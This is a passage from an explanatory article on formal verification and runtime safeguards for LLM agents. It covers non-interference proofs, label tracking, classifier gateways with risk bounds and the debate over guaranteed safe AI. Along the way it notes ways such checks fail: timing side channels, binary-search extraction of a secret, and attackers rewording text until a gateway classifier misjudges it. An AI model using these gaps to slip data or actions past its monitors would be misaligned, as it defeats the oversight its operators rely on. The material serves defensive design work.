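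3. They receive the same public inputs.
4. A state is bad if their public outputs differ.

IC3 can then search for an invariant of the combined system. In the example, it would immediately find a violation, because the copy with a budget of 100 refuses a quote of 150 and the copy with a budget of 200 accepts it.

The buyer can't avoid this leak, because it has to refuse quotes above its budget. But a supplier can learn much more by sending repeated quotes. If there are 1,024 possible budgets, it can identify the right one with ten quotes by halving the range each time. The developer could permit the accept-or-refuse answer as an exception and limit the number of quotes.

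If an LLM agent has the secret in its context, a model that leaves its choices unconstrained lets it send different messages in the two copies, so non-interference fails. If the agent never sees the secret, the model can require it to make the same choice in both copies as long as it has seen the same things in both. The practical way to obtain a proof is therefore to keep the secret from any agent that writes to the supplier.

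Label tracking is easier to apply to running agents. Code marks the secret and everything derived from it, then blocks marked data from leaving. This needs only one run, and "no marked data has left" is an ordinary state invariant. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe recent agent systems that work this way. The method is cautious, so once an agent has read the secret, even a "done" message may be marked. Neither method detects leaks through anything the model omits, such as how long the agent takes to reply.

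### When the requirement is about meaning

No exact test can show whether advice is harmful. A developer can have a classifier judge each message and a gateway block any that fail. IC3 could then prove that every message sent has passed the classifier. That proof would hold even if the classifier missed 2% of harmful messages and the gateway let them through.

Reducing each judgement to yes or no can make the problem worse. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an agent wants to send an outside service text based on two messages. A classifier gives one message a 45% probability of containing confidential information and the other 25%. A gateway that blocks only messages above 50% lets both through. But the probability that at least one contains confidential information is 59% if the two are independent, and could otherwise be as high as 70%.

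The system calculates an upper bound on the risk of a whole sequence of actions. It does not assume that the individual probabilities are independent, and it takes the worst case over every way they could be related. The exact calculation grows exponentially, so the system uses a faster approximation that can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it. The gateway blocks an action if the bound is too high.

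This bound is sound only if the classifier's probabilities are sound. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't affect how often the classifier fails, and they leave testing this to others. The assumption is strong for agents that read web pages and email, because an attacker can keep rewording a message until the classifier misjudges it.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) seeks guarantees that cover much more than coordination. It proposes combining three components: a world model that describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Such a proof covers every situation in the model, whereas testing covers only a sample. People can also check the proof without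 trusting the AI that wrote it.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that formal guarantees depend on the world model and the specification. A proof is about symbols, and there is no complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology to put into it. Even with such rules, nobody could measure a real situation accurately enough to obtain strong guarantees.

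Dalrymple and colleagues allow for probabilistic guarantees and for uncertainty in the world model. Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, answered Dickson and other critics in January 2025, arguing mainly that an incomplete model can still be useful if it errs on the side of caution.

The unconstrained-choice model is cautious in this way, and it works for the edit token because a gateway controls all the variables that matter. For medical advice, however, a cautious model of the patient would have to allow for almost any reaction, so hardly any advice would count as safe. A less cautious model would depend on facts about people, which a proof cannot supply.

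Proofs take much less work to produce than they did before 2024 because LLM agents can now write many of them. This strengthens the case for proving whatever a developer can specify exactly, but specifications are no easier to get right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* identifies specification as the bottleneck. It also finds that no existing approach is at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and able to preserve the agent's usefulness.

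A developer can still replace part of a vague requirement with an exact one. Code can't check that medical advice is harmless, but it can check a dose against an approved table if agents must enter any dose in a separate field. An invariant can then guarantee that no agent sends a dose above the limit in that field, though the accompanying text could still be harmful.
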